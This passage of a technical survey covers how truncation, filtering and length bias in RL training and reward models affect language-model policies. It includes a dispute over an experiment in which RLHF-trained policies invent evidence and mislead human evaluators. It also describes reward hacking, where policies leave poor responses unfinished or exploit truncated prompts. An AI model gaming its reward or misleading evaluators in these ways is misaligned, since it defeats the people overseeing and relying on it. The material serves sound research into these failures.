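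Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of noise. A short limit cuts off many responses that were going well, so penalizing them sends a misleading signal. A long limit cuts off few of them, and the penalty then mainly teaches the model to be concise. This doesn't explain why He and colleagues found no benefit at 8K. The two groups started from different models and used different training questions, and either difference could be the reason.

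### Why the filter can favour not finishing

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows how filtering out cut-off responses affects PPO, which uses a critic in place of the group average. PPO updates two networks, the policy (or *actor*) and the critic, so a developer can drop cut-off responses from either or both updates. Dropping them from both changes the goal of training.

Take one prompt and treat each response as a single action. Let C be the set of responses that finish, p the probability that a response finishes, and m the average reward of those that do:

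m = (1/p) · Σ π(y) R(y), summed over the responses y in C

The critic learns to predict the average reward of the responses it trains on. Normally that is the average over all responses. If the trainer drops the cut-off ones, an accurate critic predicts m instead. The actor then trains on finished responses only, with advantage R − m, so its average update is

E[(R − m) ∇ log π(y) | C]

To find out which quantity this update increases, differentiate m. Both the sum and p depend on the policy, so the quotient rule gives

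∇m = (1/p) · Σ R(y) ∇π(y) − (m/p) · ∇p

Since p is the sum of π(y) over C, ∇p is the sum of ∇π(y) over C. The two terms combine into

∇m = (1/p) · Σ (R(y) − m) ∇π(y)

Finally, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), and π(y)/p is the probability of y given that the response finishes. Substituting both gives

∇m = E[(R − m) ∇ log π(y) | C]

which is exactly the actor's update. Training therefore maximizes the reward of the responses that finish, and places no value on finishing.

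Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.5 on those, and another finishes 20%, with an average of 0.8. If unfinished responses get zero reward, the first policy averages 0.45 overall and the second 0.16. The filtered objective is higher for the second policy because it averages only the finished responses.

A policy could drift toward leaving poor responses unfinished. Suppose nine of ten attempts finish, with a total reward of 4.5 and an average of 0.5. If two of those nine earned 0 and the policy leaves them unfinished next time, the total stays the same, but the average over the seven finished attempts rises to 0.64. In training, a poor finished response gets a negative advantage, which lowers its probability. Some of that probability can move to unfinished responses, which never get a negative advantage.

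Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems that give partial scores. Each step used 512 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and the critic trained alone for the first 30 steps. When cut-off responses were dropped from the training of both the policy and the critic, the average reward of finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100% and overall reward stayed low. The same filter also increased cut-offs and worsened scores on maths problems where responses were limited to 8,192 tokens.

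The derivation assumes a perfect critic and leaves out PPO's limits on each update. It also treats the response as a whole, while PPO assigns an advantage to each token, and the identity need not hold for these per-token advantages. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that cut-offs will increase. But more than a year earlier, He and colleagues had seen the same combination of better finished responses and lower overall accuracy in GRPO, which has no critic, so critic error can't explain their result.

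The policy exploits the trainer's rule for deciding which responses count, rather than a mistake by the scorer, so this isn't quite reward hacking in the usual sense. Even the average observed reward goes down if one counts all the responses.

### Keeping cut-off responses for the critic

Zhou and colleagues' repair is to drop cut-off responses from the actor's update only. The critic still trains on them, so it learns to predict the overall average, V. If cut-off responses earn 0, then V = p · m. Replacing m with V in the actor's update adds one term:

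∇m + (m − V) ∇ log p

The new term pushes p up whenever finished responses have a higher average reward than responses overall. Its weight is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 for the policy that finishes 20% of the time and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the one that finishes 90% of the time, so the push weakens as a policy finishes more often. If cut-off responses had a higher average reward than finished ones, the term would push p down. That could happen with the −1 penalty for summaries if most finished summaries scored below −1.

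This still differs from ordinary training, which would follow the gradient of p · m, or p · (∇m + m ∇ log p). The repaired filter gives finishing only 1 − p times as much weight, relative to improving the finished responses, as ordinary training does. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered updates disappears as cut-offs become rare.

On the programming problems, dropping cut-off responses from the actor's training alone worked better than dropping them from both networks' training or from neither. Training without any filter repeatedly collapsed. But the run with actor-only filtering also had a burst of cut-offs and a fall in reward near step 160, and two of three such runs collapsed in a later comparison. On the maths problems, actor-only filtering did as well as unfiltered training for a while, then collapsed too.

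Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining trouble to noise in the critic's training. Even a critic that perfectly predicts a prompt's average reward will miss the rewards of individual responses, and the larger these errors are, the more the prompt affects the critic's updates. Cut-offs can make this worse. If half the responses to a prompt finish with a reward of 0.8 and the rest are cut off and earn 0, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. If all the responses earn between 0.45 and 0.55, the standard deviation is at most 0.05. Zhou and colleagues measured the critic's gradients at three points in training and found that prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger gradients.

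Their full method, EasyPPO, divides each prompt's weight in the critic's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four smaller critic updates. PPO programs usually shrink gradients that are too large, and in a smaller batch an outlier drags fewer other responses down with it. None of the three EasyPPO runs on the programming problems collapsed. The best validation scores on the three tasks were:

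| Method | Programming (FrontierCS) | Maths (AIME 2024) | Search (Search-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, nothing dropped | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, dropped from the actor only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

These results come from one run per method and task. On maths, dropping cut-off responses from the actor did worse than dropping nothing, and EasyPPO beat ordinary PPO by only 1.5 points. Much of EasyPPO's advantage seems to come from the steadier critic, so the results are weak evidence on whether an actor should ignore cut-off responses.

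### When penalizing is worse and when dropping is

Penalizing cut-off responses does harm when many of them would have ended in a correct answer. This is common when a model that tends to write 12,000 tokens has an 8K limit, and less common at 32K. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested models with limits of 32K and 64K. The share of cut-off responses hardly changed, so most responses that ran past 32K tokens also ran past 64K. At such limits, a penalty mostly affects responses that were not close to an answer. It still affects some that would have been correct, since Liu and colleagues' models gained about 2 points on AIME 2024 when the test limit doubled.

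The damage from penalizing truncated responses also tends to shrink during training, because the policy learns to finish more often and fewer responses get the misleading zero. He and colleagues could restore longer reasoning later by raising the limit. The exceptions are when the limit is so short that whole groups of responses get zero reward, or the penalty is so large that the policy avoids long answers it ought to give.

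Dropping cut-off responses from both the update and the baseline (the critic's prediction or the group average), by contrast, leaves nothing in the update to discourage responses from exceeding the limit. As more do, fewer are left to train on. This is usually the worse error, although the motive, fairness to long reasoning, is sound. If a short limit cuts off many good responses, it is safer to drop them from the update but keep their rewards in the baseline. Raising the limit is better still if the developer's budget allows.

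Filtering out unfinished responses also changes which problems the policy learns from. *DUET* (2026) warns that it removes the slowest and least certain prompts, so training leans towards problems the policy already solves. To save tokens, its method stops most responses that are unusually long and have not reached an answer, but it lets a random few continue to their natural end and reweights them to represent the ones it stopped.

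Limits on the number of turns cause the same problem for agents. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, drops any run in which the agent fails to submit an answer in time or makes no successful tool call, to stop the policy from imitating its own malformed runs. But training already makes a run less likely if it scores below the baseline, so the filter is only needed for malformed runs that score well. Dropping the other malformed runs removes a useful penalty. The same risk arose at the coding company Cursor when invalid tool calls were dropped.

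A developer can detect the drift by plotting the share of cut-off responses and the overall reward next to the reward of finished responses. The reward of finished responses looked healthy throughout the failed runs of both He and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. To choose between a penalty and a filter, the developer also needs to know what share of the cut-off responses would have been correct, and can estimate it by letting a random sample of them run past the limit.

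## Reward models that are not given the whole text

A reward model can receive incomplete text even when the response finishes well within the generation limit. The code that trains or calls the reward model may truncate inputs to a maximum length, or a template may leave out something the model needs for scoring, such as the article being summarized.

### What libraries do with text that is too long

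Training software can skip an over-long input, cut it, or stop with an error. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation page, the TRL library's reward model trainer drops a whole preference pair if the prompt and either response together exceed a limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. EasyDeL, another open-source library, has the same default and also drops the pair, according to its *reward config* page.

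Dropping pairs that are too long keeps the reward model from training on truncated text, but it also changes what the model learns. Under the default limit of 1,024 tokens, a 500-token prompt leaves room for responses of up to 524 tokens. If either response is longer, both are dropped, so the model gets few chances to learn when a long answer is better than a short one. TRL's GRPO trainer sets no length limit when it calls the trained reward model. A model trained with the default settings may therefore have to score a 3,000-token response, although none of its training examples had more than 1,024 tokens. It receives the whole response but may score it badly.

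verl stops with an error by default. The setting in verl's *Config Explanation* concerns the prompts that the policy receives, and a developer can change it to cut from the left, the right or the middle. The last option keeps roughly equal parts of the beginning and the end. verl's documentation used to advise developers with large datasets to cut from the left, because checking the length of every prompt took too long. The prompt truncation in Trinity-RFT, another training library, is equivalent to verl's "right" option, according to Trinity-RFT's *Align configuration with veRL*. A project that followed the old verl advice and then switched libraries could therefore start losing the opposite end of its long prompts.

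Software from the AI hardware company Cerebras lets developers keep either the start or the end of a fine-tuning example when truncating it. By default, it tries to preserve the response by cutting the prompt instead.

An error is inconvenient but impossible to overlook, whereas developers can easily miss truncation or filtering unless they count how many inputs it affects.

### What a 2,048-token limit removes

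A 500-token prompt and a 3,000-token response total 3,500 tokens, not counting the few that a chat template adds. Truncating them to fit a 2,048-token limit removes 1,452 tokens.

| Side of the cut | What remains of the prompt | What remains of the response | What the response loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All 500 tokens | First 1,548 tokens | Last 1,452 tokens |
| Left | Nothing | Last 2,048 tokens | First 952 tokens |
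| Middle | All 500 tokens | First 524 and last 1,024 tokens | 1,452 tokens in between |

In the maths response from the first section, cutting text from the right removes the answer and cutting it from the left removes the problem. Either way, the reward model can only score whether the text looks like a good solution. Cutting from the middle keeps both the problem and the answer but leaves an unexplained jump in the working, which the reward model may score as a mistake.

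The policy partly controls what gets cut because it controls the length of its response. The reward model receives the whole text if the response is at most 1,548 tokens long. Beyond that, if the cut is on the left, each extra token removes one token of the prompt, and at 2,048 tokens the prompt is gone. A policy could then answer an easier question than the one in the prompt, and the reward model could not detect it. This hack is a deduction from the arithmetic, and the work covered here does not report it. It would increase the reward only if long responses without a visible prompt scored better than shorter ones with it.

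Cutting text on the right may instead discourage long responses. The reward model that Huang and colleagues examined gave low values before the end of a response. With such a model, a response that runs past the limit scores badly wherever the cut falls, so the policy learns to stay below the limit.

Truncation can also remove the end-of-sequence token, where a reward model normally computes its score. RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a blog post on why scores on it vary, lists truncation by the tokenizer as a source of problems, especially when the program has to add an end-of-sequence token. If the program adds the token and then cuts from the right, only long responses lose it. If the program cuts first, the token marks a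 truncated response as complete.

### A scorer that never received the story

A dispute over an RLHF experiment shows what can happen when a scorer lacks the source material. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more correct. They used two datasets. For QuALITY, which contains reading-comprehension questions, the policy had to choose between two answers about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. For APPS, which contains programming problems, it had to write a program that passed the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

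They trained the policies with PPO against three scorers. Two were reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about these passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models. The scorer for programs ran only the two easiest tests for each problem to imitate human checking, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

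People then judged the policies' output from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Correctness barely changed with training, but the evaluators approved more of the output and made more mistakes:

| Task and scorer | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
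|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counted only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. The trained reading policies invented more believable evidence and argued for one side throughout, whereas the untrained one sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. This is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness did become more accurate, and they misled people far less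 often when they were wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) questioned the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They planned to build on the experiment and first reran it with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained policies gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

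A likely explanation is that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and cut versions. GPT-4o judged the cut story insufficient to answer the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the full story, so its comprehension was reasonably good.

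On these figures, the policy could learn very little. If it answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the other 86.4%, it would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if it guessed on every question. Partial clues might raise that slightly. Wen and colleagues were therefore almost certain to find that correctness didn't improve on this task.

When scoring the policy's arguments during training, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The task-specific model had also been trained on examples that left out the story. A better reward model could not have fixed this, because without the story it could only have become better at recognizing which arguments usually sound right.

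### What changed when the story came back

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2, the original policy model, has a context window of 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take 128,000. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

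The size of the gain is a little uncertain. A training curve in the appendix of the same post rises from 36% to 70%. A policy that guesses between two answers should get about 50%, so a score of 36% suggests that some responses contained no readable answer. The post describes responses that hit the length limit before giving an answer. Some of the rise probably comes from the policy learning to finish in the right format.

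A second run makes the result harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but truncated the stories again and withheld them from the scorer. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but there was no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while reward rises. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but it can't by itself explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. Either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to prevent that fall, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test them separately. The second run contradicts their summary, which attributes the original hacking "entirely" to the missing text.

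Chandna and colleagues also define hacking narrowly. Wen and colleagues' main claim, that people approved more answers although correctness hardly changed, did not depend on a fall in accuracy. In the second run, accuracy hardly changed either, and Chandna and colleagues' note on their plots implies that the reward still went up. If so, that run looks rather like the original finding and counts as reward hacking in the usual, broader sense. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the arguments from that run also became more convincing to people.

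They also retested only one of the three settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was trained without the stories, but they didn't test this. Each run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

Truncation is less of a problem for the programming result. The code truncated problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened about 30% of them (35% according to the post's summary), and it also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the policy towards dense code, which is harder for people to check, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if it accounted for most of the effect. The scorer's main weakness in this task was that it ran only two of the 34 tests, a deliberate choice that Wen and colleagues described in their paper.

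### Was the missing story a bug?

Wen and colleagues say it was part of the design, at least for the scorer. In a reply included in a version of Chandna and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, they explain that they wanted to simulate flawed supervision, and that real people don't have time to check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments on supervising AI systems had also used judges who couldn't read the full text. Wen and colleagues say truncation is common in popular training libraries, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can. They add that they never prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded deception directly.

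Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this and presents its setup as standard RLHF. They also point out that judges in the earlier work had a tool that checked whether each quotation came from the story and, in some versions, a second model that argued for the other side. Wen and colleagues' setup did not penalize the policy for inventing quotations.

The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,500 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, and the human evaluators had three minutes. A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme case of an evaluator without enough time to read it. The reply is much less convincing about the policy. The earlier experiments tested whether a weaker judge can supervise a model that has more information than the judge. A policy given a tenth of the story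 has hardly more information than its judge, and on most questions it has no honest way to earn the reward. Cost may explain why the policy's text was cut, but the experiment still isn't a good model of RLHF in general.

The control run in the original paper showed that the training code could raise correctness when the reward tracked correctness. But that reward came from an answer key and didn't need the story, so the control didn't test what a reward model could have done with the full text.

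The most useful test of what happens when a reward model lacks the source material would give the full story to the policy and withhold it only from the reward model. Chandna and colleagues always gave it to both or cut it for both. Their jump to 72% shows that the story matters, but not how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward model. If true arguments are easier to make convincing, a policy that could read the story might have answered correctly even when the reward model lacked it. The policy might also have learned that invented quotations get equally high rewards.

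The original experiment still shows that a policy raised its reward in training while its scorer lacked the source, and that people who had the source found the trained policy's wrong answers more convincing. This is good evidence that this kind of blind spot can matter in practice, but weak evidence about how often RLHF misleads people when the pipeline passes on the whole text. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment measures how strong the incentive to mislead is, though they don't dispute that it exists.

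### Reward models trained on half of each response

Other experiments make truncation look harmless, or even helpful. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every preference pair to the first half or less and trained reward models on what remained. The reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small open model, and Qi and colleagues tested them on RewardBench. These are the results for Skywork, one of the three preference datasets they used, in percent:

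| Part of each response kept | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.7 | 70.4 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 75.85 |
| First 50% | 73.2 | 71.1 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 75.88 |
| First 40% | 70.4 | 69.7 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 76.35 |
| First 33% | 58.7 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 70.00 |
| First 25% | 59.8 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 74.5 | 69.92 |

Including the second half of each response in training did not raise the reward model's total score. Results with the other datasets were similar. When the model trained on only half of each response, the total fell from 73.9% to 73.3% with UltraFeedback and rose from 66.0% to 72.2% with the RLHFlow dataset. On UltraFeedback's test data, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and still 70.5% when only the first tenth remained.

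Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with those of a baseline model. After adjustment for length, the model won 21.5% of comparisons before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, and 25.2% after training on half of each response.

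They conclude that the difference between a good and a bad response tends to appear early. In their example, two responses say which of 9.9 and 9.11 is larger, and each states its answer in the first sentence. They found a similar pattern when they compared a DPO-trained model with the model it started from. The two models' choices differed most in the first few tokens of a response and grew more alike after that.

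The totals are equal, but the category scores differ widely. Compared with the model trained on full Skywork responses, the one trained on half of each response scored about 7.5 points lower on ordinary chat and about 7 points higher on reasoning. The model trained on the first 40% scored 10 points lower on chat and more than 10 points higher on reasoning. In the RLHFlow data, cutting half of each response raised reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%. The cut probably removed some misleading cue, or these scores vary a lot between training runs, since it seems unlikely that a model learns to judge mathematics and code better by never reading how a solution ends. Qi and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

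They warn that training on truncated data may improve the metrics while moving the model further from what people really want, a problem they call shallow alignment.

### Why the benchmark can't reveal blindness to endings

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better response in a pair the higher score. A model that ignores endings loses points only on pairs where the ending decides which response is better, and such pairs may be rare in ordinary data. Suppose they make up 50 of 1,000 pairs. A model that uses the whole text and has 76% accuracy gets 760 pairs right. A model that is equally accurate on the other 950 but guesses on these 50 gets 747. Ignoring endings would therefore lower its score by 1.3 points, a difference that is easy to miss given the variation in the table above.

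The blind model might do even better than that, because the beginning of a response usually predicts the end. A response that sets up a problem correctly is more likely to solve it, and one that opens with a careless summary will probably stay careless. A reward model can therefore judge a response from its first half, and on a fixed set of responses it will usually be right.

Reinforcement learning can stop good openings from predicting good endings. In the earlier example, Policy B's visible halves were good but its hidden halves were mostly wrong. A benchmark of responses collected in advance can't show what happens in this case, because none of its responses come from a policy trained against the reward model being tested. Qi and colleagues' reward models never scored responses from such a policy either. Their DPO runs used a fixed set of pairs and no reward model.

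Pairs of responses that differ only near the end, for example in whether the final step is correct, can reveal whether a reward model is blind to endings. If the input limit removes both endings, the two scores must be equal. The pairs must be long enough to exceed the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a reward model could get a perfect score on a benchmark of short responses even if the training pipeline removed half of every long response.

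## Long texts that fit the window but are judged badly

A scorer can receive the whole text and still judge it badly because of its length. Many reward models favour length itself, so they give the longer of two equally good answers a higher score even when both are short. Many scorers also become less accurate as their input grows, whichever answer is longer. A policy can exploit the preference for length by writing more, but it can exploit the loss of accuracy only if the scorer's errors favour something the policy can produce.

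### How preference data teach a reward model to favour length

People often choose the longer of two answers, partly because it tends to contain more. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used preference data in which the chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%. Suppose a reward model knew nothing about two answers except which was longer, and added d to that answer's score. Leaving out ties, its average training loss would be

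−0.58 log σ(d) − 0.40 log σ(−d)

The standard training loss is smallest when e^d = 0.58/0.40, or d ≈ 0.37, so minimizing it produces a length bonus even though the imbalance in the data is modest. The bonus is less useful to a model that also recognizes good content, but length is much easier to learn than content quality.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked how reward models learned individual preference pairs. The models stayed nearly undecided on most pairs. In most of the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer response was the preferred one, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the longer response. Most of the length bias may therefore come from a small set of easy examples.

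Zhao and colleagues' ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 80% of test pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 59% of those in which it was shorter. The overall accuracy of 71% doesn't show this gap, because pairs in which the better answer is longer are more common and raise the average.

### The 2023 finding that length explained most of the gains

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B policies with PPO on three kinds of data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack) and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length,

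R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target between 120 and 250 tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
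| Win rate after PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates are against the starting model and come from simulated annotators, which are language models and may also have favoured long answers. But length alone can't explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons at an average of 141 tokens, while the policy trained on the length-only reward won 56% at 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model helped, because it kept the policy from padding answers with repetition, so the policy made them longer through more descriptive writing.

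Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation with length. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, it also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

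### Later corrections and their side effects

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier corrections failed partly because they assumed a linear relation between length and reward. In their data, reward rose steeply with length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones, but for long answers the relation was mostly noise. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction while still fitting people's choices. Of the two accuracies, the first fell from 80% to 71% and the second rose from 59% to 67%, while overall accuracy fell by about two points.

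Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rewrote answers to be longer or shorter without changing their meaning. In 47% of almost 50,000 pairs, most of these rewrites reversed the reward model's choice. They had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the 47% is not an estimate for preference data in general. After they retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the rewrites, PPO produced answers that were 45% shorter, and the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%.

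The retrained reward model itself looks less impressive. Its accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer rose from 25% to 49%, and it scored 51% on RewardBench, both near chance. The training removed the preference for length but apparently gave the model little other basis for judging answers, which makes the policy's large improvement hard to explain.

Other measurements suggest that length bias is persistent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between reward and length of 0.27 to 0.47, including for models trained to have no length bias. A further correction raised one of these correlations from 0.37 to 0.44 and left several others statistically unchanged. Some correlation is legitimate if the longer answers really are better.

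A length correction can also shorten responses but make them worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens from the reward. Responses got shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The reward model evidently also favored a confident tone, and the policy shifted toward that once longer responses no longer earned more reward.

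Lamparth and colleagues explain why ordinary tests miss this. A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of responses and subtracts that amount. A test on the same responses will therefore always show that the dependence is gone, but the policy goes on to write different responses. The researchers prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to make this distinction.

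One study examined two published length corrections on five reward models. It found failures that earlier tests had missed because the test responses differed from the policy's own responses.

The newest judges still have some of this bias. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that judges were less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. The gap was 11 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5. It ranged from 13 to 33 points for 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Elaborate answers differ in formatting as well as length, and length alone seems to matter less, since making the worse answer longer left 94% to 99% of pairwise verdicts unchanged. When Subramanian supplied a reference answer and asked only whether the response agreed with it, the gap for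 one decision model, Jev, shrank from 13 points to almost nothing, but this method requires questions with a single checkable answer.

### What Long-RewardBench measures

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether scorers detect when a response doesn't match a long document. Each of its 1,900 items has a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two to four responses. The tasks include document question answering, summarization, code and safety, and most come from existing long-text datasets.

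Tang and colleagues produced worse but still plausible responses by having models answer with the relevant documents removed, part of the source cut off, or thousands of distracting tokens added. They then ranked the responses using automatic metrics, such as word overlap with a reference summary, so some of the "correct" rankings are probably wrong.

In a preliminary test, four judges compared pairs of responses to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B got nearly 100% of the document questions right. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges scored below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems. An 8-billion-parameter judge did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter ones.

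The pairwise results across all tasks, rounded to whole percentages, are less uniform:

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 65 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 57 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 60 | 45 | 33 | 46 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65 | 55 | 27 | 17 | 19 | 1 |
| Con-J after long-text training | 65 | 55 | 55 | 48 | 53 | 74 |

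Llama-3.3-70B gets 75% at 4K here, so the collapse at that length in the preliminary test depends on the task. Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B get their highest scores on the longest inputs, probably because the mix of tasks changes with length. For example, 107 of the 140 safety items are in the 4K group and none is longer than 16K. Gemma 2 scores zero on the longer items because they don't fit in its 8,000-token context window.

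### How a judge can score far below chance

A judge that guesses between two responses gets 50%. To score 17% it must either prefer the worse response systematically or fail to give a usable verdict. If v is the share of items on which the judge gives a readable verdict and a is its accuracy on those, then

score = v × a

Tang and colleagues attribute below-chance scores to responses in the wrong format, since the judges often stopped following the instructions on how to present a verdict when inputs were long. Con-J's score of 27% at 16K, for example, could mean that it gave a readable verdict 46% of the time and was right in 60% of those cases.

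Two ordinary reward models support this explanation. They output a score for any input, so they can't fail by getting the output format wrong. Without any training on long texts, they averaged 47.6% and 50.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the ranking tasks. Random guessing would score 37.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9%.

Training on the verdicts of a judge that prefers worse responses would push the policy toward writing them. When the judge gives no readable verdict, the policy mostly learns nothing from the response, at least if the trainer gives every such response the same reward. But if that reward is 0 and unreadable verdicts become more common as responses grow, training would favor shorter responses.

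Besides problems with format, Tang and colleagues found that some verdicts ignored the context and some contradicted the judge's own explanation, for example by naming one response when the explanation favoured the other. They also compared how much different parts of the input affected the output with how much attention the model gave them, and found that influential passages often received little attention.

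### Stretching the window and retraining the judge

Tang and colleagues tried to improve how Con-J judges long texts by extending its context window beyond the native 32,000 tokens. They tested further training on long texts and YaRN, a method that rescales the signal encoding each token's position so that positions up to 128,000 resemble those seen in training. Both methods helped somewhat on long inputs but clearly lowered accuracy on the short ones in RewardBench, and at 128,000 tokens the judges showed a strong length bias.

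Tang and colleagues say these methods adapt a model to a target length at the expense of its general ability. Neither method specifically trains a judge to check a response against its context. Rescaling can also change how the model processes short texts, which may explain part of the loss.

Their method has two stages. The supervised stage needs reliable verdicts on very long inputs, which even strong models struggle to give. So they pick out the passages that matter, have a strong model judge the responses against this short version, and then put the discarded text back around it. They train the judge on the full-length input with the verdict from the short version. They also mix in ordinary short preference data to help preserve the judge's existing skills.

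In the second stage, several models score each response separately and explain their scores. A majority vote sets the preference, and a variant of DPO then trains the judge to favour explanations that agree with the verdict over ones that don't. Both stages together took at most 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Con-J's average on the full benchmark rose from 27.5% to 43.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 31.3% to 43.9%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Con-J kept its accuracy on RewardBench, while Qwen3-8B lost about three points.

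Much of this gain may come from the judge giving readable verdicts more often, rather than from better judgment. In the table above, Con-J improves a great deal where it had scored far below chance, but hardly at all at 4K and 8K. Between 8K and 64K, the retrained judge still scores only 48% to 55% when choosing between two responses, where guessing would score 50%. Only at 128K, where it scores 74%, does it seem to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

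### Reward models that hardly use the context

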